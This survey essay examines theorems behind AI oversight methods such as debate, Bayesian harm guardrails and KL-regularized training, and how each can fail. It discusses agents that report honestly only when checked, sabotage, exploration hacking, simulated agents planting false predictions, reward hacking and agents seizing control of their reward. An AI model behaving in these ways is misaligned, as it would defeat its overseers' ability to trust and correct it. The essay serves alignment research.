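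The difficulty is greater when a debater writes the text the judge reads, because the debater can choose wording that leads the judge to the answer it is arguing for. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses debate turns designed to separate wording from content. A content plan fixes a turn's evidence, claims and conclusion, and a style plan changes only how the turn presents them. If O's answers depended only on content, changing the style plan would not change them.

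Judgements that depend on earlier questions are harder to accommodate. Suppose people become stricter after seeing many flawed studies. In a full run of M, the judge assesses 499 studies before reaching the 500th, but in the debate the judge sees only the 500th and may guess that someone has objected to it. Adding the judge's history to the question doesn't help, because the two histories differ. The judge in the debate then gives a different judgement from the one M would have used.

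A designer can reduce this problem by defining M so that each judgement comes from a new person who sees only one question and doesn't know whether it is in dispute. This makes the debate match M, but it may make M less reliable, since people who see a study in isolation may miss problems that a comparison would reveal.

When answers are random, even small effects of context matter. Suppose that 75 percent of people call a study flawed when they see it in isolation, and 76 percent do when they know it is disputed. For K = 1, this difference is six times the verifier's tolerance of 1/600, so an honest debater who predicted 75 percent would almost certainly lose the challenge. The answers must also be independent, so the verifier cannot get its millions of samples by repeatedly asking the same few people.

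### The premises of a debate safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what such an argument would need beyond a theorem about debate. They consider an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline datacentre. The agent works on a question for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as false results.

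Their argument has four premises.

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by adopting a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly larger fraction ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

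Theorems about debate mainly support the second premise, which Buhl and colleagues divide into two parts. They first need to show that the system's answers match those of an ideal computation, apart from small perturbations. This computation, which they also call M, expands every possible argument and counterargument and consults human judges, or a model that simulates them, at the end of every branch. M would take too much computation to run, and the debate is meant to produce the same answers with much less.

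They then need to show that M's answers are true for most questions in the domain, even after the perturbations. This requires several further assumptions:

- Breaking questions into trees of arguments tends to lead to the truth. This could fail if a term changes its meaning from one branch to another, or if some truths depend on experience that nobody can put into an argument.
- Human judges make only limited systematic errors. Random errors should average out over the course of training.
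- The model that simulates the judges reproduces their judgements with only limited systematic error.
- Small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues call this stability, and it plays a role similar to the K-Lipschitz condition.

They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Trial debates in mathematics could compare judges' decisions with known answers, but judges who do well there might not do well on questions whose answers nobody can check.

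The sketch uses a newer protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them. Buhl and colleagues hope that this protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. The protocol returns no answer to questions that are not stable, so instability makes the system less useful but does not cause false answers.

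The first premise concerns training, so an ideal judge would not establish it. A system might never try some successful strategies during training, and training cannot reinforce strategies the system never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that the lack of a reliable way to rule it out is a major gap. For the fourth premise, they assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They then argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could commit before the next reset.

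Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They report that, in experiments with human and AI debaters, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked. This benefit had not yet carried over to settings where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

M resembles the random oracle in the two-step method, since nobody can run or build either one. But cryptographers can prove a scheme secure from the random oracle's exact definition, whereas it is a hypothesis about both people and arguments that M's answers are true.

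### A theorem about an ideal Bayesian predictor

Other alignment arguments idealize a predictor. A guardrail, for example, might block any action whose predicted probability of harm is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how such a guardrail could bound the true probability of harm when the correct theory of the world is unknown.

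The paper compares the predictor to a committee whose members hold different theories. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the others may outvote the one member who correctly foresees harm. Always following the most pessimistic member would avoid this but give implausible theories too much influence. The paper's solution takes both plausibility and harm into account.

Let τ stand for a theory, h(τ) for the probability of harm that it predicts for a proposed action, and P(τ) for its posterior probability, meaning its probability after the predictor has taken the observations into account. The predictor selects the theory τ̃ for which P(τ) · h(τ) is largest and uses h(τ̃) as its estimate. The basic theorem makes these assumptions:

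- The predictor considers a finite or countable set of theories, no two of which give the same probabilities to all observations.
- The true theory τ* belongs to this set, and the predictor gave it a probability above zero at the start.
- The observations are independent samples from τ*.
- The predictor calculates the posterior probabilities exactly.

Under these assumptions, with probability 1 there is some number of observations N after which

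h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃).

The cautious estimate is then never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that the posterior probability of τ* approaches 1 as observations accumulate, so after some point no theory is more probable. By the choice of τ̃, P(τ̃) · h(τ̃) is at least P(τ*) · h(τ*). Since P(τ̃) is no larger than P(τ*), h(τ̃) must be at least h(τ*).

The theorem does not give a value for N, and the bound can fail before the predictor has made N observations. Suppose one theory has probability 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.1, while another has probability 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.8. The two probabilities multiply to 0.09 for the first theory and 0.08 for the second, so the predictor selects the first and estimates the risk at 0.1. If the second theory is true, the real risk is eight times as high. Once the second theory is at least as probable as the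 first, the predictor selects it and the estimate rises to 0.8.

A system that acts in the world rarely makes independent observations. For dependent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen δ. One simple bound follows from Markov's inequality, which also gave the size of an exceptional set for hash functions. If the theory τ* generated the data, the average of 1 divided by its posterior probability is at most 1 divided by its prior probability. The posterior probability of τ* therefore falls below δ times its prior probability in at most a fraction δ of cases.

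If the true theory started with a probability of 1/1,000 and δ is 1/100, there is at least a 99 percent chance that its posterior probability stays above 10⁻⁵. The predictor can then use the highest estimate of harm among the theories above this threshold. This rule is very cautious because some theory with a probability of one in 100,000 may well predict harm from a harmless action.

The debate theorems apply to any judge who behaves like a function, but the proof of the Bayesian theorem applies only to an ideal predictor, one that computes exact probabilities over a set of theories that includes the truth. A real predictor might underestimate the probability of the theory that predicts harm. If the true theory is missing from the set, the posterior settles on the theories closest to it, which may predict much less harm than the true theory does.

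### From an exact predictor to a trained one

A successor to this work, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), considers a trained predictor that only approximates the Bayesian posterior. The predictor is trained on statements that carry information about their sources. Most ordinary text enters the data as a record that someone made a claim, so the predictor has to work out separately whether the claim is true.

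The training process never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor trained this way "disinterested". In deployment, a guardrail uses the predictor's estimates to withhold answers that would raise the risk of harm too much.

Bengio and colleagues' theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would carry a risk of harm above a set limit when used behind the guardrail. The bound requires that dangerous predictors be rare among the predictors that fit the training data equally well, and that training not steer towards them. They argue that such predictors would be rare because getting past the guardrail would take coordinated underestimates of harm across many queries.

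The second requirement is necessary because training doesn't draw a predictor at random, just as nobody drew SHA-256 at random from all functions. Bengio and colleagues argue that, without a reward for consequences, nothing in training directly favours a dangerous predictor, and any tendency to favour one would be accidental. The argument therefore depends crucially on how strong such accidental tendencies could be.

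The theorem still defines safety relative to an ideal predictor, the exact Bayesian posterior given the training data, which may differ from the truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly could approve an action that causes it, and would still count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes due to limited data or computation from their guarantee. They also give only requirements for converting source texts into labelled statements, not a complete algorithm.

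## Alignment failures that need no flaw in the overseer or predictor

A generic failure is an alignment failure that can occur even with an ideal overseer or predictor. It is the counterpart of a generic attack in cryptography. Applied to alignment, the common reading of random-oracle proofs would imply that if a method is safe with an ideal overseer, any failure in practice must exploit a flaw in the real one. We can test this claim by imagining a judge who never errs, or a predictor that does exact Bayesian inference, and checking whether the system can still fail.

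### An error that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they found in 2020 while testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often defend a false answer with a long argument that contained a fatal error, while neither debater knew where the error was. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose such an argument has 10,000 steps, and the conclusion follows only if all of them are true. Exactly one is false. The honest debater has good evidence that the conclusion is false, but this evidence doesn't reveal which step is wrong. The ideal judge correctly assesses any step the debaters present.

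If the honest debater challenges a random step, the judge finds it correct with probability 9,999/10,000, in which case the dishonest debater wins. Even if the judge checks 100 random steps, the chance of finding the error is only 1 percent.

Now suppose the honest debater defends a true conclusion with a sound argument of the same length, and the dishonest debater insists that it contains an error somewhere. The judge checks 100 steps and finds nothing wrong. An obfuscated argument would pass the same check 99 percent of the time, so a judge who was initially 50 percent confident that the argument was sound should now be only 50.3 percent confident.

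Barnes and Christiano give an example based on RSA-2048, a published 2048-bit product of two large primes. A fast test that doesn't find the factors shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, and argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims about factors is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could factor RSA-2048.

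If the debaters keep halving the range, they reach a single number after about 1,024 rounds, because the smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴. An honest debater who has to guess which half contains the factor guesses correctly in every round with probability about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. The judge only has to check whether one number divides another, and does so perfectly.

This failure is a counterexample to the claim that every failure exploits a flaw in the overseer. It arises because the honest debater lacks the unlimited computing power that the original debate theorem gave both debaters, which would have let it factor the number. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could explore small parts of an enormous argument to show that the whole could be trusted. They concluded that if the honest debater runs in polynomial time, debate can establish little more than answers with a proof short enough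 to write out and check.

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by having one debater write out the entire argument. This works only when the argument, written in steps that a person could judge, is short enough for an AI system to produce.

Barnes and Christiano accept that judges could learn to recognize obfuscated arguments in the RSA-2048 case, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard while checking the proof behind the fast test is easy. The judge could then treat a failure to find an error as evidence for the proof but not for the claim about factors.

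Barnes and Christiano could not find a similar distinction in the physics questions they used in their experiments, such as one about a ball on a string. For these questions, a debater could build an obfuscated argument from subclaims that sounded reasonable and had roughly an even chance of being true if the answer was false. Honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. Two of them already had around 30 steps each when less than half of either had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a step to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably an unreasonable demand.

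### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents the debate safety case's protocol, which doesn't require the honest debater to find the error. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats with that subclaim until the question is simple enough for the human judge.

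The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error if it gets the direction of the error right, and loses points if it gets the direction wrong. Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify which. The estimator can treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the single false one. Each subclaim then gets a probability of 0.9, while the main claim, which requires all ten, gets a probability of 0.

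If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time. It is wrong one time in ten and loses 0.9. Its average gain is

0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 0.9 is too high also gives an average of 0. The prover can come out ahead only if it can locate the false subclaim better than chance. The estimator therefore wins by expressing the right amount of doubt, even though it cannot find the error either.

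Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's gain from false claims in this way, on average over the questions. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. Whenever the prover can detect a systematic error in the estimates, the proof adjusts them to remove it. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover can no longer tell the estimates from the truth.

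Nobody can run this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and training would still have to find it. The estimator must also be larger than the prover, by a factor that includes q · 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That term is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so a practical version would have to use few subclaims per round.

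### Arguments that survive small errors

The protocol creates a new problem for an honest prover, because a dishonest estimator can cast slight doubt on each of many true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the changes are correlated.

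An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If we pick one subclaim at random and make it false, each answer changes with a probability of only 1/10, but the conclusion always fails. An argument that needs more than half of its ten subclaims is more stable, with ρ = 2. If all ten are true, overturning the conclusion requires making at least five false, so the answers change with an average probability of at least 1/2.

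Stability also determines how much training the systems need. In ordinary recursive debate with q subclaims per round and d rounds, an honest debater who challenges subclaims at random may need about qᵈ debates to find one error. In prover-estimator debate, about ρᵈ debates are enough to give a useful training signal. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, prover-estimator debate needs about 64 debates if ρ = 2 and a million if ρ = 10.

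This matches an exception that Barnes and Christiano made in 2020, when they wrote that we could still trust a large argument if it would take many errors to make it wrong. Scientific conclusions that rest on many independent studies may have this property, but a mathematical proof usually doesn't, because one false step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof assistant and use debate for the rest.

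The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in its argument. The theorem replaces the assumption that an honest debater can find any error with the assumption that an honest prover can find a stable argument. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities in its definition of stability, which caused an error in the main theorem. The 2026 version corrects this.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) found that even a correct verdict does not determine everything a debater conveys to the judge.

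### Correct rewards and the systems they train

Even if an ideal judge rewards every answer correctly, the trained system may not pursue what the judge rewarded.

In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Evan Hubinger distinguished the loss function, which training is designed to minimize, from the objective that a model learns to follow internally. Outer alignment means matching the loss function to human goals, and inner alignment means matching the model's own objective to the loss function.

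Suppose a system must give a yes-or-no answer in each of 1,024 possible cases, and an ideal overseer supplies the correct answers for 1,000 of them. The system can answer the other 24 cases in 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. All of these fit the training data perfectly, but only one is correct in all 1,024 cases.

An AI agent's wrong answers can follow a pattern. Suppose that during training, an overseer checks every report an agent writes on its own work and rewards only honest ones. An agent that always reports honestly earns the same reward as one that reports honestly only when it expects a check. The overseer has made no mistake, but the second agent may lie once the checks become less frequent.

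*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes Hubinger's definition of a stronger condition, outer alignment at optimum, which a loss function meets if every possible model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. How strict this condition is depends on which cases count towards optimal performance.

If only the training cases count, both reporting agents are optimal, and almost no loss function satisfies the definition. If every case that could arise in deployment also counts, the agent that lies when unchecked is no longer optimal. The definition is then easier to satisfy, but training does not guarantee that the model is optimal in this sense. Some researchers have objected that most of the difficulty then lies in what "optimal" requires, since any mistake in an unfamiliar situation shows that the model was not optimal.

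Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats outer alignment as the question of whether we would like a model if it really were trying to optimize the loss function. A yes rules out one source of failure, but training may still not produce such a model, so the overview assesses inner alignment separately.

The best reply is that training isn't equally likely to produce every model that fits the data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Such a preference would favour the honest agent, because "report honestly" is a shorter rule than "report honestly if someone will check".

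The reply is weaker when the unwanted rule is also short. "Say whatever the overseer will reward" is about as simple as "report honestly", and both rules produce the same reports under an ideal overseer. The reports differ only if the overseer is absent or the agent gains control of the reward.

### Agents inside the universal prior

A preference for short programs has stranger consequences when a predictor has unlimited computation. The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, gives weight to every computer program that could produce observations, and halves that weight for each extra bit of program length. The predictor discards programs that disagree with what it has observed and uses the rest to predict the next observation.

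Paul Christiano argued that such a predictor could be "malign", meaning that its predictions might serve the goals of agents simulated inside some of these programs. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. Given enough time, agents with goals may evolve in them.
2. These agents could work out that their universe has a short program and that what they do therefore affects the Solomonoff prior.
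3. They could look for other universes in which someone uses the prior to make important decisions, and simulate those universes.
4. They could then arrange for simple features of their own universe, such as the state of a particular location, to reproduce the observations that the predictor receives. This would give their program a high weight.
5. At an important decision, they could send a false prediction that serves their goals.

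The argument works only if this indirect route is short compared with a program that simulates our universe and picks out the observations directly. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with agents in it. A rough estimate for the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that follow fixed rules, is 16 bytes. Xu estimates that identifying one important decision based on the prior takes a megabyte or more of information. The simulated agents can work out much of this information themselves, so their program doesn't need to contain it.

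This can happen even though the predictor is accurate. If a program of K bits gives the true probabilities, it has a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ in the mixture. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of observations at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability, so its total loss is at most K bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true probabilities.

This guarantee is strong over a long run, but it allows isolated errors, and agents who wanted to influence one decision would need only one error. If the true program is one megabyte, K is 8 million bits. Giving a probability of about one in a million to something that was certain to happen uses up 20 bits of the bound, so the bound permits 400,000 such mistakes.

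One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts lying must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program contains the laws of a universe, and agents in that universe decide to start lying, so the program itself contains no instruction to do so.

Critics have also doubted that simulated agents could control the output, since the agents cannot see which part of their universe the program reads or whether it reverses what it reads. Defenders reply that the agents could try many simple possibilities at once, and that only a small fraction of these attempts need to succeed. Both sides are comparing program lengths that nobody can calculate. If either the direct or the indirect program is just 10 bits shorter than the other, it receives about a thousand times as much weight.

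*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so agents inside a program cannot literally simulate someone who uses it. For a predictor with limited computing power, the malign prior argument requires that understanding the prior well enough to influence it takes less computing power than using it. A reply in the discussion accepts that the simulated agents need a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains them, but argues that such gaps are common because different algorithms often solve the same problem with very different efficiency.

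Another possible response is that the predictor is right. If it has good reason to believe its observations come from a simulation, we should take this possibility seriously too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly retracts an earlier endorsement of this view.

Whether the malign prior counts as a failure of an ideal predictor depends partly on what "ideal" means. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* proposes defining optimal performance so that a predictor outside a simulation must know it isn't in one. The malign prior then becomes an inner alignment problem, because a predictor misled by simulated agents would not be performing optimally. This definition is more useful, but under it exact Bayesian inference alone would not make a predictor ideal.

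The argument is too speculative to support an estimate of how likely such a failure is. But it does show that a safety proof needs a suitable prior, or some way to limit the harm from rare errors, in addition to exact inference and good average accuracy.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A much simpler problem arises when people react to a prediction. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and let f(p) be the true probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate only if p = f(p).

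Suppose f(p), the probability of a run when the published forecast is p, is 5 percent if p is below 20 percent and 90 percent otherwise. Forecasts of 5 percent and 90 percent are then both exactly right, so accuracy does not favour the harmless one. A predictor with complete information about the bank and its customers can still cause a run by publishing the 90 percent forecast, without making an error.

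Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because people react to it. If drivers avoid a road whenever the published risk of congestion is at least 50 percent, the true risk might be 10 percent after a forecast of 50 percent or more and 80 percent after a lower one. When people's reactions change continuously with the forecast, at least one accurate forecast exists, but there may be several.

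These examples assume that people see the prediction and that their response affects the outcome. One solution is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. This question has a single answer, but that answer may be wrong once people act on it. Another solution is to train the predictor without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose for their disinterested predictor. This removes a direct incentive to cause the run, but someone still has to decide which of the two accurate forecasts the predictor should give.

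### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

An ideal predictor can also fail as a safeguard for another system. Developers often train a base language model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, such as a score for helpful answers. Because the reward is imperfect, they also penalize the model for departing too far from the base model.

The usual measure of this departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained system chooses action a with probability π(a) and the base model with probability β(a), it is

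KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)).

If the base model gives an action a probability of 1/1,000, a system that always takes that action has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base model gives the action zero probability, any system that might take it has an infinite divergence. A limit on the divergence therefore rules out actions the base model would never take and keeps its unlikely actions unlikely.

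The difficulty is that the base model is only an imitation of the people the developers trust. Suppose those people would never take a certain harmful action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1 percent because its data do not rule it out. The model is still close to them, since the divergence of their behaviour from the model's is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A system that behaves exactly like the base model takes the harmful action 1 percent of the time, so it has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

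Cohen and colleagues show that this can happen even when the imitator performs exact Bayesian inference over all computable models, with more weight on shorter programs. Suppose all of its data come from before 2030. One model predicts that people will keep behaving as they do now, while another predicts that they will do so only until 2030 and then act to maximize the agent's reward.

Both models fit the data equally well, so the data cannot change their relative weights. If the second model takes Δ more bits to describe, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Every other model has a similar variant. An agent that starts maximizing reward in 2030 therefore has a total divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator, however long it continues. For Δ = 100, this limit is about 69 nats. Most of the divergence would occur at the start, because the imitator would soon assign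 the new behaviour a high probability.

Δ can be small because it covers only a description of the reward, a target level of reward, a search procedure and the event that triggers the change. It does not depend on how well the trusted people behave. More data help only by making new events harder to describe, and only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

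This is dangerous only if obtaining nearly the highest possible reward is itself harmful, for example because the best strategy is to take control of the reward. The agent must also be capable of finding such a strategy, and the limit on total divergence must be loose enough to permit it. The failure therefore requires a flawed reward but no error in the imitator's inference. The imitator correctly leaves open behaviour that its data don't exclude, and the agent uses that uncertainty.

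Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in conversation with a student played by Mixtral, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's own behaviour by a total of 10 or 20 nats over 256 tokens.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence, and continuing the pattern then used little more. With 10 nats, it managed this less consistently. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the 10-nat result would be plausible under an accurate model of teachers only if about one in 22,000 conversations went this way. Cohen and colleagues think even that rate is far too high. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts,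 it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian predictor and silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

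A different measure of distance may be worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 1 percent on this distance would let an agent take a catastrophic action with 1 percent probability, even if the base model perfectly copied people who would never take it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose one model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two actions, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious imitator assigns 0.6 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is the probability that it asks a person for help.

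If the set includes a correct model of the trusted people, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would. A policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the people. If the correct model was among those considered at the start, then for any δ, a suitable plausibility threshold keeps it in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

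This is a good answer in theory, but nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator. It would also need people available to help, and it might prevent an agent from using effective methods that no person would try. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend this where an error could be catastrophic.

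### What follows from a failure

A theorem with several premises guarantees its conclusion only when all of them hold. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, but we can't tell which one from the theorem alone.

Prover-estimator debate gives a concrete list. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that training reaches a suitable equilibrium and the prover almost always has a stable argument that it can support. If a system trained in this way gives a wrong answer, at least one of the following is true:

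- The judges' answers, or the instructions for combining them, lead to a false conclusion.
- For too many questions, the prover had no stable argument or could not answer all of its subclaims.
- Training did not reach the required equilibrium.
- The questions in deployment differ from those in training.
- The question belongs to the small fraction that the theorem allows the prover to get wrong.

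Only the first entry can involve a flaw in the overseer, and even then the instructions may be at fault instead. For predictors, the list includes the choice of prior, people's reactions to the predictions and how another system uses them. A failure is therefore evidence of a flaw in the overseer or predictor only if there is separate evidence against the other entries.

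## Overseer errors when a trained system is optimized against them

Suppose we have ruled out every other explanation for a failure, so that a wrong answer requires an error by the overseer. Few hash functions belong to the exceptional set of any given attack, but every human judge makes some errors. How much we learn from ruling out the other explanations therefore depends on how easily a trained system can find those errors.

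### Searching many arguments for one error

Suppose a judge errs on 1 percent of arguments, and a system produces n independent arguments and submits the one the judge rates highest. The chance that the judge errs on at least one of the n arguments is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for n = 100 and 99 percent for n = 500.

Submitting whichever argument the judge rates highest favours errors that make arguments look better than they are. If the judge underrates a sound argument, the system submits another, so the error may not decide the outcome. But the system will submit an unsound argument that the judge rates above every sound one whenever it is among the candidates.

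A judge would have to be extremely reliable to withstand a long search for arguments that fool it. If a system tries a million independent arguments, the judge can err on no more than about one argument in 100 million to keep the chance of even one error below 1 percent.

Arguments from one system tend to resemble each other, so 500 of them may offer far fewer than 500 independent chances for the judge to err. But training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, so it can produce errors that random sampling almost never would.

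### A judge who is wrong on a limited share of questions

One response is to design a debate that tolerates some errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from a computation that would give safe answers if the human judge made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. Real judges also make systematic errors, which remain when we repeat the question. Irving therefore assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by how often each comes up (the distribution μ), and that nobody knows which ones.

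In the protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false.

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
2. Alice and Bob hold the debate. Whenever it puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
3. The judge's answers to all other questions stand.

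If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice can win only if some argument for her claim survives an ε-fraction of errors. This protects against false claims because Bob can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers, so the debate runs as it would with an error-free judge.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's only argument needs the right answers to five questions, Bob can mark one of them and win, even if her claim is true. If she has eleven separate arguments that share no questions, Bob can spoil at most ten, and she wins with one that remains. True claims with only fragile support can therefore lose, as in prover-estimator debate.

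Bob's rule covers every possible question, so he cannot write it out. Irving suggests using cross-examination instead, where a frozen copy of Bob decides whether to mark each question. The protocol tests the copy on samples from μ to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this. It is also unclear how well the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

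### Natural and induced distributions

The assumption about ε means little until someone specifies μ. μ could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have been trained to play well. Irving warns that the two can be very different, because trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions, almost all of them in the small fraction that the judge gets wrong.

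Suppose the judge is wrong on a fraction ε of questions from the natural distribution. If training makes no question more than K times as common, the judge is wrong on at most Kε of the questions in the debate. With ε = 1 percent and K = 10, this bound is 10 percent. With K = 100 it is 100 percent, so the low natural error rate no longer guarantees any accuracy in the debate.

Cryptographers face a milder version of this problem. Bellare and Rogaway required a protocol to be independent of the hash function that would replace the oracle, whereas training on a judge's verdicts makes the questions depend on that judge.

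Measuring ε on the induced distribution avoids the mismatch. Developers can observe this distribution in the trained debaters' behaviour, while they may not know the natural one. But they can sample the induced distribution only after training, and further training changes it. Irving stresses that the limit on errors is an assumption for either distribution. A protocol could also decline to answer when the induced questions differ too much from familiar ones, which would make it safer but less useful.

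### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that, for some questions, larger teams with more time and expertise can produce more accurate answers, which gives some information about ε if we know μ. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

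The first reply can bound the judge's error rate. If an expert team rechecks 300 questions drawn at random from μ and finds no errors, we can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. This assumes that the experts don't share the judge's mistakes, which is hardest to verify on the questions that motivated the objection. The second reply sets ε to the error rate the system can tolerate, but the judge's actual error rate may be higher.

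In his other objection, Dai replaces the human judge with an oracle that determines whether any program eventually halts. Suppose the debate is about one program T, and μ gives every program equal weight. The questions relevant to T are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark all of them. Alice then seems able to win only if she can prove by herself that T halts. Irving's reply dealt with measuring ε and did not address this example.

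A very broad μ makes the protocol too strict. Suppose 1,000 questions bear on a topic and ε is 1 percent. If μ covers a million questions equally, Bob can mark 10,000 of them, including all 1,000 relevant ones. If μ covers only the relevant questions, he can mark just ten. The narrower choice gives Alice a fair chance, but it requires the judge to be right on 99 percent of questions about this topic, which is a much stronger assumption.

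### When a proxy reward can be exploited

Researchers have studied the same problem in reinforcement learning, where the reward is usually a proxy, such as an overseer's rating, for what the developers want. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another that the true reward ranks higher.

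"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking, although it gives the same score to some choices that the owner values differently.

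This second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time averages 0.5 proxy points but 1.5 true points.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. On the set of all policies in a finite environment, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If no small change to the policy moves two such sums in opposite directions, they must rank all policies identically. The result still holds among only the policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward.

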